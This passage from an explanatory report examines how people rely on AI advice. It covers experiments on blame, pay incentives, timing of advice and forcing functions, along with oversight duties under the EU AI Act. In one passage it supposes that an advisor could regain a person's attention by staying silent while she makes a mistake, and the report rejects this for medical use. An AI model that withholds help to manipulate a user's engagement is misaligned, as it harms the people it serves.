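In one experiment, decision-makers could either keep 100 points or keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset scheme. Some first read advice to be selfish or to be generous, written by GPT-4 or by a person. A separate group of 633 Americans then learned about the advice and what each decision-maker had done. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point spent took three from the decision-maker. All points converted to real money, but the researchers carried out the punishments for only a random tenth of the evaluators.

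Evaluators spent an average of 4.34 points punishing people who had been selfish after advice to be selfish, 5.41 when there had been no advice, and 6.12 when the selfish choice went against advice. Following selfish advice therefore reduced the punishment by about a fifth compared with receiving no advice. Punishment did not differ significantly between AI and human advice, although evaluators held selfish decision-makers more responsible for their choice when the advice they followed came from an AI.

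Evaluators punished even generous people slightly more if those people had ignored the AI's advice. They spent 2.21 points punishing someone who was generous after the AI had recommended selfishness, compared with 1.74 points when it had recommended generosity. Some people apparently dislike seeing others ignore advice, whatever the advice was.

These results support the direction of the assumed effect but not its size. People punished selfish choices made against advice about 1.4 times as much as selfish choices that followed it. At that ratio, a person protecting herself would follow advice that had more than about a 42% chance of being right, which is much closer to 50% than to 25%.

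The comparison is loose. Someone who keeps the money after reading a plea for generosity makes a selfish choice that shows what she values, while an internist who rejects a correct suggestion makes a mistake that shows at most that she was careless or too sure of herself. People may judge the internist more mildly for that reason, or more harshly because her mistake can kill someone, whereas the evaluators were dealing with only a few pounds. We can't tell from this result what a hospital board or a jury would do.

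Leib and colleagues cite cases in which courts fined lawyers between $1,000 and $15,000 for relying on AI-generated advice. In one, a judge recommended a $15,000 fine for an attorney who had relied on AI tools and filed documents containing false information. A lawyer can look up a case before citing it, so an AI's mistake is a poor excuse. Where a professional has an obvious duty to check, following the AI may be riskier than overriding it. If an error after following the AI were twice as bad for the professional as an error after overriding it, she should follow only advice with more than a 67% chance of being right.

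Managers can also unfairly blame a user who was right to trust the system. Research on responsibility in human-machine teams suggests that outside observers may overestimate how much the user contributed to a result, and so blame her for a bad outcome. A person may therefore face blame whichever way she decides. She can't set her own threshold for relying on the system until she knows which errors her organisation will forgive. If a hospital doesn't tell her, she has to guess from what happened to the last colleague who got into trouble.

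### Legal duties and the problem of control

The EU AI Act puts duties on the organisations that build and use high-risk AI systems to support the people who oversee them. Article 14 requires designs that let people oversee the system effectively, stay aware of automation bias and disregard the output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 delayed them to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products.

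Neither article makes the overseer pay compensation if someone is harmed. That depends on other law, much of it national. But an overseer who had the power to stop a bad decision is easy to blame for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. They take the blame, even when they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and its makers.

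*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets two conditions for oversight that would answer this objection. The system must respond to people's reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to a person who understood it and could have influenced it. Its example of failure is an Indian ration shop that used Aadhaar, the national identity system, and turned away people who were entitled to food. The system took no account of the constitutional commitment to food, and no identifiable person was effectively responsible for the refusal. Elish's overseer, by contrast, is easy to identify but may have been unable to influence the result.

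Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how control affects people's own sense of responsibility. They showed 274 people ten videos in which an autonomous delivery drone got into difficulty, for instance in bad weather. Each time, participants had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, a simulated AI blocked actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the tenth video, every action led to a crash.

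People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did. They also felt that they had known less and contributed less to causing it, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. Across the first nine videos, they had decided faster and more accurately than the others because the one action left to them was the right one. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings had warned of this kind of effect in military systems, where software that weakens a user's sense of moral agency could erode accountability.

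Giving participants two actions to choose from was enough to restore their feeling of responsibility, and giving them four or six did not increase it significantly. Faas and colleagues see this as good news for designers, who can remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains. But participants with two or more options also felt more responsible for the final crash, although none of their options could have prevented it. A company could therefore make an overseer feel responsible for a result by giving her a choice that cannot change it. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to do this, and argue that such oversight should not satisfy the AI Act.

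The experiment had no real consequences, and it measured how responsible people felt rather than how hard they worked. It also leaves unclear what the overseer is for, since accuracy improved only when she had no choice left. If the AI is that reliable, she adds little beyond being someone to hold responsible. Her judgement matters only if the AI sometimes makes errors she can detect, and she then needs the power and time to act on them.

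An internist with a chatbot usually has far more control than the people watching the drone. She can examine the patient again, order cultures or phone a cardiologist, so it is reasonable to hold her accountable for not doing so. That changes if the hospital has used the chatbot to justify shortening her appointments to a few minutes, because she can still override the AI but no longer has time to find out whether she should. If the system counts as high-risk, Article 26 would require the hospital to give her the support she needs to oversee it.

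## How pay changes the effort of people working with AI

A hospital can hold a doctor accountable, but researchers who hire strangers online for half an hour have little influence over them except through pay. Most experiments on AI advice therefore use money, if anything, to make people care about the answer. Whether this works depends on what the payment rewards and how much effort a better answer takes.

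### What each payment scheme rewards

Suppose the worker judging hotel reviews can accept an advisor's verdict, which is right 80% of the time, or read the review closely and be right 90% of the time. Close reading takes a minute of her time, worth 20 cents at $12 an hour. The table shows what the extra ten percentage points of accuracy would earn her under flat pay and under the three schemes that Haduong and Smith used.

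| Scheme | What it rewards | Gap in pay between a right and a wrong answer | Expected gain from close reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | Finishing | None | Nothing |
| 50 cents per right answer | Accuracy | $0.50 | 5 cents |
| The same, minus 80 cents per error | Accuracy, with a threat of loss | $1.30 | 13 cents |
| 50 cents per right answer given within 30 seconds | Accuracy at speed | $0.50, then nothing | Nothing, because she misses the deadline |

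None of these schemes pays enough to justify spending a minute reading closely. A participant might do so anyway, out of interest or because she worries that the researcher will reject careless work, but someone who cares only about money should accept the advisor's verdict.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, put this comparison into a formula. A right answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and working the case out for oneself takes effort worth λ. If *P*_AI is the AI's chance of being right and *P*_H is the person's own, she does best by accepting the AI's answer whenever

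*P*_AI ≥ *P*_H − λ / (γ + β).

With the 50-cent bonus, the last term is 20/50, or 40 percentage points, so the worker should accept any advisor that is right at least half the time. Adding the 80-cent deduction shrinks the term to 15 points, so she should accept any advisor that is right more than 75% of the time. If a right answer were worth $10 more than a wrong one, the term would be two points, and she should read the review herself unless the advisor was right at least 88% of the time.

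Over-reliance can therefore be a sensible response to the pay. The worker in this example knows exactly how good the advisor is, so better trust calibration would not change how much they rely on it.

The formula uses only the sum of γ and β, so a bonus and a deduction of the same size should have the same effect. Researchers use deductions because people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains. If losing 80 cents feels as bad as missing out on $1.60, the gap rises to $2.10 and close reading is worth 21 cents, just enough to justify it. Deductions can also discourage people. Under the scheme with the 80-cent deduction, a worker has to be right 62% of the time to break even, and one who is right 55% of the time loses about eight cents per review on average.

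### Why money can't replace having to explain

Money can substitute for the risk of a lawsuit or a lost job because it enters the formula in the same place. A large enough payment would make checking the AI's advice as worthwhile for the hotel worker as it is for an internist.

Paying people for right answers differs from making them justify their decisions, because the payment is the same whether the worker reasoned her way to the answer, guessed, or copied the AI. An internist facing a review board needs reasons that will satisfy people who may disagree with her, and research on accountability suggests that this changes how she thinks beforehand. A researcher can pay participants to write detailed explanations, but the participants have to satisfy a payment rule, and nobody asks them follow-up questions.

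Pay schemes also usually penalize an error equally whether the person followed bad advice or overrode good advice. Haduong and Smith's workers lost 80 cents in either case. A professional may expect more blame for one of these errors than for the other. Researchers could imitate that by deducting more for errors made against the AI's advice, but none of the payment experiments in this section did so.

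### Bonuses, deductions and deadlines

In the 2025 revision of Haduong and Smith's study, 302 crowd workers each judged 24 hotel reviews with AI advice that was wrong half the time. Every participant worked under all three paid schemes in the table. One group saw only the AI's verdict, another also saw the words that had influenced it highlighted, and a third read a short explanation by ChatGPT.

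Threatening people with a loss did not make their reliance on the AI more appropriate, and often made it less so. In the study's statistical model, this pressure lowered relative self-reliance (RSR), so people gave up more of their right answers. It had no clear effect on relative AI reliance (RAIR), which is how often they corrected wrong ones.

The effect depended on the explanation.

| What participants saw | Effect of the 80-cent loss | Effect of the 30-second limit |
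|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | No significant change in RAIR or RSR | No significant change in RAIR or RSR |
| Verdict and highlighted words | No significant change in RAIR or RSR | No significant change in RAIR or RSR |
| Verdict and ChatGPT's explanation | Significant change in RSR only | Significant change in both |

People who read ChatGPT's explanations also differed significantly from both other groups in RSR and overall accuracy, and the model links explanations to lower values of both. This may be because Haduong and Smith told ChatGPT which label to defend and asked it to explain, in under 50 words, why the review deserved it, so half of the explanations defended a wrong label. A worker afraid of losing 80 cents may look harder for a reason to choose one answer, and ChatGPT's explanation gives her a reason whether or not the label is right.

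Participants learned whether they were right only on two practice reviews, so pay could make them more careful but couldn't help them find out that the advisor was no better than chance.

The first version of the study, from 2024, was more optimistic. In its subtitle, performance pressure "improves" AI-assisted decision-making, while in the revised title it only "influences" it. Among 85 workers who saw no explanations, some received flat pay and others stood to lose part of a bonus for each error. On the reviews with the larger deduction, those paid by performance had a higher RAIR than those on flat pay, with no significant drop in RSR. The difference in RAIR was statistically significant but tiny (0.023 on a scale where 1 would mean no overlap between the groups). On the reviews with the smaller deduction, those paid by performance had a lower RSR than those on flat pay.

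Accuracy at spotting fake reviews was 48% under flat pay and 49% under performance pay, about what guessing would give. Holstein and colleagues cite research on crowd work which found that performance pay improves quality only on tasks where extra effort helps. Extra effort may not help most people spot fake reviews, in which case no bonus would have raised their accuracy much.

The larger deduction was also a weaker penalty than it looks. Each error took 80 cents from a $2 bonus, so three errors used up the bonus and further errors cost nothing. Someone guessing on eight such reviews would make about four errors. But participants got no feedback, so they couldn't tell when their bonus was gone.

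A much larger bonus also had little effect on people checking facts. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Some could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right. The results below are for sentences the AI fact-checker was unsure about.

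| Help from the AI | Accuracy without the bonus | Accuracy with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 72.4% |

Neither difference was significant. Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did no better with the bonus, and they still relied on the AI too much when it was wrong. This contradicts earlier research, cited by Jain and colleagues, in which higher rewards reduced over-reliance.

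The bonus seemed to help people who had no AI. On the sentences the AI had misjudged, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, though this was only just statistically significant. These sentences were harder for people too, so the bonus may have led them to try harder where effort was useful. People who could see the AI's verdict may have put their extra effort into reading the AI's argument for it.

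Two features of the study may have weakened the bonus's effect. The researchers told everyone why fact-checking AI matters and asked for quality over quantity, so people without a bonus already had a reason to try. The 80% threshold was also hard to reach. A worker who is right 69% of the time would reach it over 25 ratings only about one time in six, and would probably still miss it after a small improvement. A payment for each right answer would have rewarded every improvement.

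### Paying people to do without the AI

Holstein and colleagues tried to correct the formula's bias towards accepting the AI's answer by adding a bonus, θ, for people who work out the right answer themselves. The person then does best by accepting the AI's answer whenever

*P*_AI ≥ *P*_H + (θ*P*_H − λ) / (γ + β).

The extra term disappears when the bonus θ equals λ/*P*_H, which on average just compensates people for their effort. A larger bonus gives people an incentive to reject an AI that is better than they are.

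Holstein and colleagues tested the idea on 180 people who sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories. Participants saw the AI's answer and a rough indication of its confidence, then either accepted the answer or picked a category themselves. They had five minutes to sort up to 30 pictures. The researchers divided the participants into three equal groups.

- The standard group earned 6 pence for every right answer, however they reached it.
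- The fixed-bonus group earned 3 pence for a right answer and another 3 pence if they had chosen to solve the picture themselves.
- The targeted-bonus group earned 3 pence for a right answer and another 6 pence for solving it themselves, but only on pictures where the AI's confidence was low.

Suppose a participant is right 65% of the time and would give up 1 penny to avoid the effort of solving a picture. Under standard pay, she should accept the AI's answer if it is right more than 48% of the time. Under the fixed bonus, she should solve the picture herself unless the AI is right more than about 97% of the time. A bonus of about 1.5 pence would have cancelled the bias, so the 3-pence bonus was much too large.

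| | Standard pay | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI usually beats people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Pictures finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses had a large effect on whether people pressed the accept button, but a small effect on whether they were right. People who chose to solve a picture then entered the AI's answer 45% of the time under the fixed bonus, 32% under the targeted bonus and 17% under standard pay. One participant admitted solving tasks to collect the bonus even when the AI's recommendation was correct.

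Holstein and colleagues treat this matching as gaming, but some of it was probably honest agreement, since people who look carefully at an easy picture will often reach the same answer as the AI. Either way, the share of accepted answers understates how much people relied on the AI when pay rewarded them for not accepting. The matching also helps explain why accuracy rose on pictures where the AI was better, even though far fewer people accepted its answers there.

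The evidence that the targeted bonus improved accuracy is weaker than Holstein and colleagues suggest. The overall gain of one percentage point is about a tenth of the usual spread between participants, and could easily be due to chance with 60 people in each group. The seven-point gain where people usually beat the AI could also be due to chance. The paper reports both gains as highly significant, but the test statistics are roughly ten times larger than groups of this size should give, probably because the method of weighting participants made the sample look much bigger than it was. The fall in accepted answers is large enough to remain significant after correcting for this.

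The targeted bonus also made the task more mentally demanding, and people finished fewer pictures. By a rough calculation, they got 15.4 pictures right in five minutes, compared with 16.3 under standard pay. A busy clinic might not accept that trade-off, although one that cares most about avoiding mistakes might.

### Paying for originality or quality

Writing tasks have no single right answer to copy from an AI, and pay can change how much of the AI's text people keep. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) ran two preregistered experiments, meaning they published their main hypotheses and analyses in advance. In one, 200 people wrote a short story of 250 to 350 words, and in the other, 400 people wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera.

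Each experiment had four conditions. Half of the participants wrote alone, and half had to use a chatbot at least once but could otherwise ignore it. Within each half, some could earn a bonus for originality and others for technical quality.

Access to the AI made the texts more alike on most of Jo and Raghavan's seven measures of similarity in meaning and style. The AI's first full drafts were even more alike, so people restored some variety by editing and asking for changes.

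People who used the AI produced more varied work when they were paid for originality than when they were paid for quality. For the camera pitches, the difference was significant on six of the seven measures. For the stories, which came from a smaller experiment, the differences were mostly in the same direction but not significant.

Jo and Raghavan measured how people used the chatbot by calculating what share of the short word sequences in each final text came from its replies. In the median camera pitch, the share was 67% under the originality bonus and 87% under the quality bonus, though both groups put about the same effort into writing prompts. Story writers paid for originality spent up to 50% more time on their prompts without a matching gain in variety. These analyses were exploratory, so they are weaker evidence than the comparisons of variety.

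People can engage with an AI without relying much on its text. Story writers who kept little of what the AI wrote still sent it almost three prompts on average and spent about three minutes writing them. Most of what the originality bonus changed happened afterwards in the text editor, so measuring only the conversation would have missed it.

A language model that graded the texts gave slightly lower marks for technical quality to those written for the originality bonus. When Jo and Raghavan compared texts with the same mark, they still found more variety under the originality bonus in most comparisons, so weaker writing doesn't explain all of the difference in variety.

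The two bonuses differed in how competitive they were as well as in what they rewarded, so competition may have caused some of the change. People paid for originality read that they were competing against thousands of entries and that only the best, at most the top quarter, would receive a bonus. People paid for quality imagined a writing class, and all of them could earn the bonus by meeting the standard.

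If a hospital rewarded an internist for writing notes in her own words, she might rephrase the chatbot's summary without checking any blood results. The experiment shows that pay can reduce copying, but it measured variety in short stories, which is no guide to whether a diagnosis is correct.

### How researchers usually set the pay

Most researchers studying AI advice don't explain why they paid participants what they did. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 studies of crowd workers making decisions with AI, published up to November 2023. They counted 47 that reported both base pay and a bonus, and 41 that reported base pay alone, although their totals imply 36 for the second group. Researchers usually set the amounts by rule of thumb, and only a few mentioned a minimum wage or the recruitment platform's recommendation.

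Bonuses mostly depended on accuracy, but the rules varied. Some studies paid for each right answer, and some paid only above a threshold, such as $5 for more than 65% accuracy. Others paid for completing an optional survey, or for one randomly chosen decision if it was right. A few deducted money for errors. These rules give people different reasons to check the AI's advice, so reliance can differ between studies that use the same AI and the same task.

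Only 12 of the 97 studies discussed how pay might have affected their results, and only five discussed how they had explained the payments to participants. Participants' beliefs about their pay matter more than what they later receive. In one study, participants read that at least the top half would earn a bonus for thorough work, and the researchers then paid it to everyone. Haduong and Smith did something similar in the first version of their study, eventually paying every participant the same $5 on top of the base pay.

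Kaur and colleagues propose five steps for designing payments.

1. Decide what the payment is for, such as fair compensation, careful reading or an imitation of real stakes.
2. Set base pay according to the difficulty of the task, the minimum wage and, if possible, a small trial.
3. Design any bonus by choosing its size, its type, the behaviour it rewards and the rule that turns performance into money.
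4. Ask participants whether the pay seemed fair and whether it motivated them.
5. Consider how the payments may have affected the results, and report this.

The third step can conflict with a study's purpose. Paying extra for right answers when the AI is wrong could discourage copying, but in a study of how people rely on AI in ordinary life, it would also mean paying for the behaviour being measured. Kaur and colleagues recommend against this bonus in one such case.

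The steps would make studies easier to compare, but they don't show which payment best imitates a professional's stakes. The studies that Kaur and colleagues reviewed had conflicting results even on whether stakes matter. One found that rewards affected over-reliance, while another found that the amount at stake did not change how much lay people trusted a model.

### From paid participants to accountable people

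A crowd worker who accepts bad advice may be careless, or she may have worked out that checking isn't worth her time. Before applying results from crowd workers to doctors, a reader should compare the pay for a right answer with the time it takes to find one. If checking takes a minute and a right answer earns 6 pence, the results may reflect the payment more than human judgement.

Professionals won't necessarily rely on AI less. An internist has more to lose from an error than the worker judging reviews, but her time is also worth more, and her salary is usually the same whether or not she checks the chatbot's answer. When her clinic is running an hour late, an extra minute with one patient leaves less time for the next. The ratio in the formula could be larger or smaller for her than for the worker, and nobody has measured it.

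A specialist knows much more about her task than a crowd worker does. Crowd workers who can't recognise a fake review gain little from trying harder, so a bonus that fails to improve their accuracy is poor evidence that stakes don't matter to a specialist. She can use extra effort to examine the patient or question a test result. But she also has a reputation to protect, and may use that effort to defend her first opinion.

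The people in the final data are also an unusual group. Haduong and Smith rejected about 75% of submissions to the first version of their experiment because participants failed attention checks, seemed distracted or used AI to write their answers. This was reasonable for studying how attentive people use advice, but a hospital can't discard the decisions its doctors make while distracted, so an advisor that works well in such an experiment may do worse there.

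Crowd experiments are better evidence of how people respond to a particular rule than of how often professionals will make a particular mistake. When the fixed bonus rewarded people for choosing to solve a picture themselves, many collected it and still gave the AI's answer. Doctors and lawyers also face targets, and have similar reasons to meet them with as little effort as possible.

Holstein and colleagues suggest that bonuses for independent work might suit medical diagnosis and legal review, because organisations in those fields record individual decisions and eventually see outcomes. But an internist could read the chatbot's list of possible diagnoses, enter "endocarditis" as her own and collect the bonus. To prevent this, the hospital would have to base the bonus on an answer she recorded before seeing the advice. Even then, it would often learn late, or never, whether she was right.

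## When the AI should speak and how much work it should ask for

Designers can change how people use an AI advisor by choosing when it gives advice and what people must do before they can accept or reject it. They can do this without paying people or threatening them with a review.

An advisor that comments on everything can cause alert fatigue, in which people who have seen many needless warnings stop responding to the important ones. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, give the example of a driver whose car warns her about collisions as she pulls into her own garage, which she has done countless times.

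### A model of attention

Steyvers and Mayer model a person who makes a long series of decisions. Without help, she gets unfamiliar tasks right only 30% of the time but, in the standard version of the model, always gets familiar ones right. Before each decision, an AI either stays silent or gives advice, which is always right.

Her engagement is the probability that she pays attention to the AI's advice and acts on it, so it combines engagement in the ordinary sense with reliance. The AI can't observe this probability. After each decision it rises, falls or stays the same, and an update rate, η, sets the size of the change.

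| What happens | New engagement, starting from θ | Starting from 0.50, with η = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI advises, and she would have been right anyway | θ(1 − η) | 0.35 |
| The AI advises, and its advice saves her from an error | θ + (1 − θ)η | 0.65 |
| The AI advises, and she ignores it and makes an error | θ + (1 − θ)η | 0.65 |
| The AI stays silent, and she is right | θ | 0.50 |
| The AI stays silent, and she makes an error | θ + (1 − θ)η | 0.65 |

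Suppose a fully engaged internist gets five tips in a row about diagnoses she would have made anyway. With an update rate of 0.3, her engagement falls from 1 to 0.70, 0.49, 0.34, 0.24 and finally 0.17. If the next patient has something unfamiliar, she will probably ignore the advice she needs. One tip that saves her from an error raises her engagement to 0.42, but getting back above 0.9 takes six such tips in a row. Engagement in this model can recover, unlike a patience budget, which only shrinks during a conversation.

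Designers have long tried to weigh the benefit of advice against the harm of interrupting someone, but in earlier methods they had to decide how large a penalty to put on interruptions. Steyvers and Mayer don't need to set one, because needless advice already leads to worse decisions later.

Their AI estimates the person's engagement from how familiar the tasks have been and whether her decisions were right. It then simulates what could happen over the next several decisions if it speaks or stays silent, and picks the option with the higher expected number of right decisions. Each step into the future counts 5% less than the one before. Mathematicians call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process.

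Suppose the internist is fully engaged, her next case is familiar, and the one after it is unfamiliar. The table gives a simplified calculation of how much advice on the familiar case would help her there and how much it would hurt her on the unfamiliar one.

| Her chance of being right alone on the familiar case | Gain from advising now | Loss on the next case |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 21 points |
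| 90% | 10 points | 19 points |
| 80% | 20 points | 17 points |
| 70% | 30 points | 15 points |

The AI should stay silent in the first two rows and speak in the last two. Steyvers and Mayer's full calculation extends further into the future but gives the same result. The best policy is to give advice about half the time when people are right on at least 90% of familiar tasks, and always when they are right on 80% or fewer.

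### What the simulations found

In an illustrative run of 100 decisions, the tasks switched between familiar and unfamiliar every 20 steps. The simulated person decided correctly 91% of the time with the planned advice, 85% when the AI always advised and 77% when it never did.

The gap was smaller when Steyvers and Mayer tested many settings. With the standard settings, planned advice led to 86.6% correct decisions, constant advice to 83.6% and silence to 65.1%. These figures are a better guide than the single run, because its five blocks of 20 could not be split evenly between the two kinds of task.

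| Setting | Planned advice | Constant advice | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.6% | 83.6% | 65.1% |
| Engagement changes slowly (η = 0.1) | 87.0% | 80.9% | 65.1% |
| Engagement changes quickly (η = 0.5) | 86.4% | 84.9% | 65.1% |
| Person right on 70% of unfamiliar tasks | 89.4% | 88.9% | 85.0% |
| Person right on 80% of familiar tasks | 78.2% | 78.2% | 55.1% |
| Familiar and unfamiliar tasks in random order | 77.1% | 76.9% | 65.3% |

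Planning helps most when people are slow to regain their attention. It hardly helps those who are nearly as good at unfamiliar tasks as at familiar ones.

The last row deserves more attention than Steyvers and Mayer give it. They conclude that the rate at which tasks switch has little effect on accuracy, but accuracy under planned advice fell by about ten points between the slowest switching they tried and random order, and planned advice lost almost all of its advantage over constant advice. This is probably because the simulated AI chooses whether to speak before it has information about how familiar the new task is. It has to predict this from the previous task, which isn't informative when the order is random.

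An internist's patients don't arrive sorted by difficulty, so an AI that had to guess in this way would help her little. An AI that read each case first would help more. If it spoke only on cases unfamiliar to her, then under the model's rules she would be right about 90% of the time, whatever order the cases came in. Most of the benefit therefore depends on recognising which cases she finds unfamiliar. Steyvers and Mayer assume that the AI can identify these cases, but a chatbot would have to work out which they are.

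The model has never been tested on real people, which Steyvers and Mayer leave to future research. The size of every effect here therefore depends on an update rule that they chose rather than measured. They also assume that the person can tell whether she would have been right without the advice. An internist who reads a tip before making up her mind often can't know this, and she may feel that she knew the answer all along.

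The assumption that advice is never wrong matters even more. Under that assumption, every loss of engagement is harmful, but a person whose advisor makes mistakes may be right to give it less attention. The assumption also implies that an advisor's agreement has no value, although agreement can help a doctor judge how sure to be.

Under the update rule, an unaided error raises engagement, so an AI could regain someone's attention by staying silent while she makes a mistake. That might be acceptable when she is parking a car, but not when she is treating a patient.

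### Leaving people the hard cases

A field study offers some evidence that people come back more often when an AI handles the easy cases and tells them so. Galaxy Zoo is a website where volunteers classify pictures of galaxies, and most of them leave after a few. Gal, Segal and colleagues (2022), in *A new Workflow for Human-AI Collaboration in Citizen Science*, describe a version in which a neural network classified the easy galaxies and gave people mostly the hard ones. Volunteers chose between this version and the old one. The researchers randomly divided those who chose the new version into five groups. Each of the first four groups saw its own message at the start of every session, and the fifth saw none.

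The most effective message told volunteers that computers were handling the easy galaxies and that the project needed people for the hard ones.

| | Old version | New version, no message | New version, message about hard galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sessions per volunteer | 1.47 | 3.08 | 4.12 |
| Average galaxies classified | 19.5 | 36.0 | 46.4 |

The quality of the classifications, which Gal and colleagues judged by comparison with earlier volunteers' answers, did not differ significantly.

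People who chose the new version were probably keener to begin with. When Gal and colleagues matched volunteers who worked in similar ways, they no longer found a significant difference in the number of sessions between the first two groups. Random assignment makes the effect of the message more credible, but the researchers removed 456 people who had opted out of messages. Only people who saw messages could opt out, and those who did may have been the least enthusiastic members of their groups. The volunteers were also free to leave and answered to nobody, so whether they came back depended on their interest, whereas a clinician who returns to an advisor needs it to improve her decisions.

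### Learning from people when to show advice

Steyvers and Mayer made assumptions about how people respond to advice. In *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) estimate this response from data and allow for advice that does harm. For each case, they calculate the value of showing the advice as people's error rate without it minus their error rate with it.

Suppose people misjudge 30% of one type of email without an AI's verdict and 20% with it. Showing the verdict is then worth ten percentage points. If they misjudge 10% of another type without the verdict and 15% with it, showing it is worth minus five points, so the system should hide it. Giacchetta and colleagues prove that the best policy ranks cases by this value and shows advice on the highest-ranked cases first, stopping when it reaches a set limit or the value falls to zero.

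The same person can't judge a case for the first time both with and without advice. The researchers therefore used data in which some people had judged each case with advice and others without it, and trained a model to predict the error rate under each condition. The model's predictions are for the average participant, so a specialist would be shown the same advice as a beginner.

The first test of the policy used decisions that people had already made in earlier experiments. People telling fraudulent emails from genuine ones were right about 79% of the time without the AI and 76% with it. When the policy chose at most 30% of emails on which to show the AI's verdict, accuracy was about 81%. A simpler policy that showed advice on the most uncertain cases never did better than showing no advice. Advice does not necessarily help with difficult cases, because they may be difficult for the AI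 too.

Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two new studies with 545 people in total, who each judged 20 emails or 20 distorted pictures. Some participants chose when to see the AI's advice, and the policy determined the timing for others. Some groups could see advice on at most six items, and others on at most 14.

| | Participants chose when to see advice | The policy chose |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pictures | 77% | 80% |
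| Accuracy on emails | 83% | 82% |
| Final answer matched the advice, pictures | 93% | 91% |
| Final answer matched the advice, emails | 96% | 85% |

The policy was significantly better on pictures but made no significant difference on emails. The researchers suggest that people were less willing to follow advice they hadn't asked for. If everyone in the policy's email group had followed the AI's advice whenever it appeared, their accuracy would have been 85%.

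This explanation is plausible but not established. The 96% comes only from people who had asked for advice on those emails, and they were probably unsure and ready to accept it. The 85% includes people who already had an answer and saw no need for help, so the two figures would have differed even if nobody minded unrequested advice. Giacchetta and colleagues say the studies can't show whether lower adherence caused the result.

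The policy also treats each case separately, so it can't account for advice on one email reducing attention to the next. Steyvers and Mayer's planner accounts for this effect but not for bad advice. A system for clinicians would need to account for both, and neither team has tested one.

Selective disclosure also creates a problem for anyone accountable for a decision. Suppose the system identifies endocarditis as a possible diagnosis but doesn't tell the internist, because it predicts that the suggestion would mislead more doctors than it would help. If the patient has endocarditis, a review board will want to know why the internist never saw the suggestion. Letting her ask for the advice at any time would at least leave the choice with her, though the experiment with pictures suggests that people don't always ask when it would help them.

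### When the AI should ask the person a question

Sometimes the AI needs information from the person. The internist's chatbot found out about the tooth extraction by asking about dental work. It could have looked in the dental records first, but that would have taken time and might have failed.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study this choice for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In their model, one person oversees several agents, each of which lacks one piece of information. In every period, an agent can search the records, do work that doesn't need the missing information, or send the person a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question per period. After asking, an agent can keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

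Each failed search makes the next one less promising. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is in the records at all, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

*p*α(1 − α)^*k* / [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)^*k*].

If *p* is 60% and α is 50%, the first search succeeds 30% of the time. The chance that the next search succeeds drops to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and 8% after three. At some point another search is no longer worth doing, and the agent should ask instead.

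An agent with other work to do can have reason to ask sooner. Suppose the person is available in one period out of four, and the agent has three periods of other work left. If it asks now, there is a 58% chance that she answers before it finishes and the question causes no delay. If it asks only after finishing, it has to wait with nothing to do.

Wang and colleagues also prove that nobody can find the best order for the questions by scoring each agent separately, because answering one agent makes the others wait. They developed a method that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, the method's total burden, including delays, searches, interruptions and the person's time, was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible. It was also 18% to 31% lower than under three standard rules for deciding when to ask.

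These savings depend on Wang and colleagues' assumptions that the person always answers correctly and that each interruption burdens them equally, however many came before it. But in Steyvers and Mayer's model, needless messages make a person less attentive to later ones. If questions have the same effect, an agent should search longer before asking than Wang and colleagues' method recommends. Jeong and colleagues' taxonomy includes refusals and endless clarifying questions among the reasons people leave.

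### Making people think before they accept advice

A designer can also require the person to do some work before acting on the advice. Researchers call these requirements cognitive forcing functions. They began in medicine and aviation as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", in which a doctor pauses before settling on a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three alternatives to showing an AI's suggestion immediately, using 199 crowd workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI named the right ingredient 75% of the time. One group answered first and could change the answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. A second group waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third saw it only if they clicked a button. For comparison, other participants saw the suggestion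 and an explanation immediately, or worked without the AI.

The table shows how well participants found the ingredient. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another, so it combines them.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

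People who had to think first followed wrong advice less often, and more of them found the right ingredient. But when the advice was wrong, they still did much worse than people who saw no advice.

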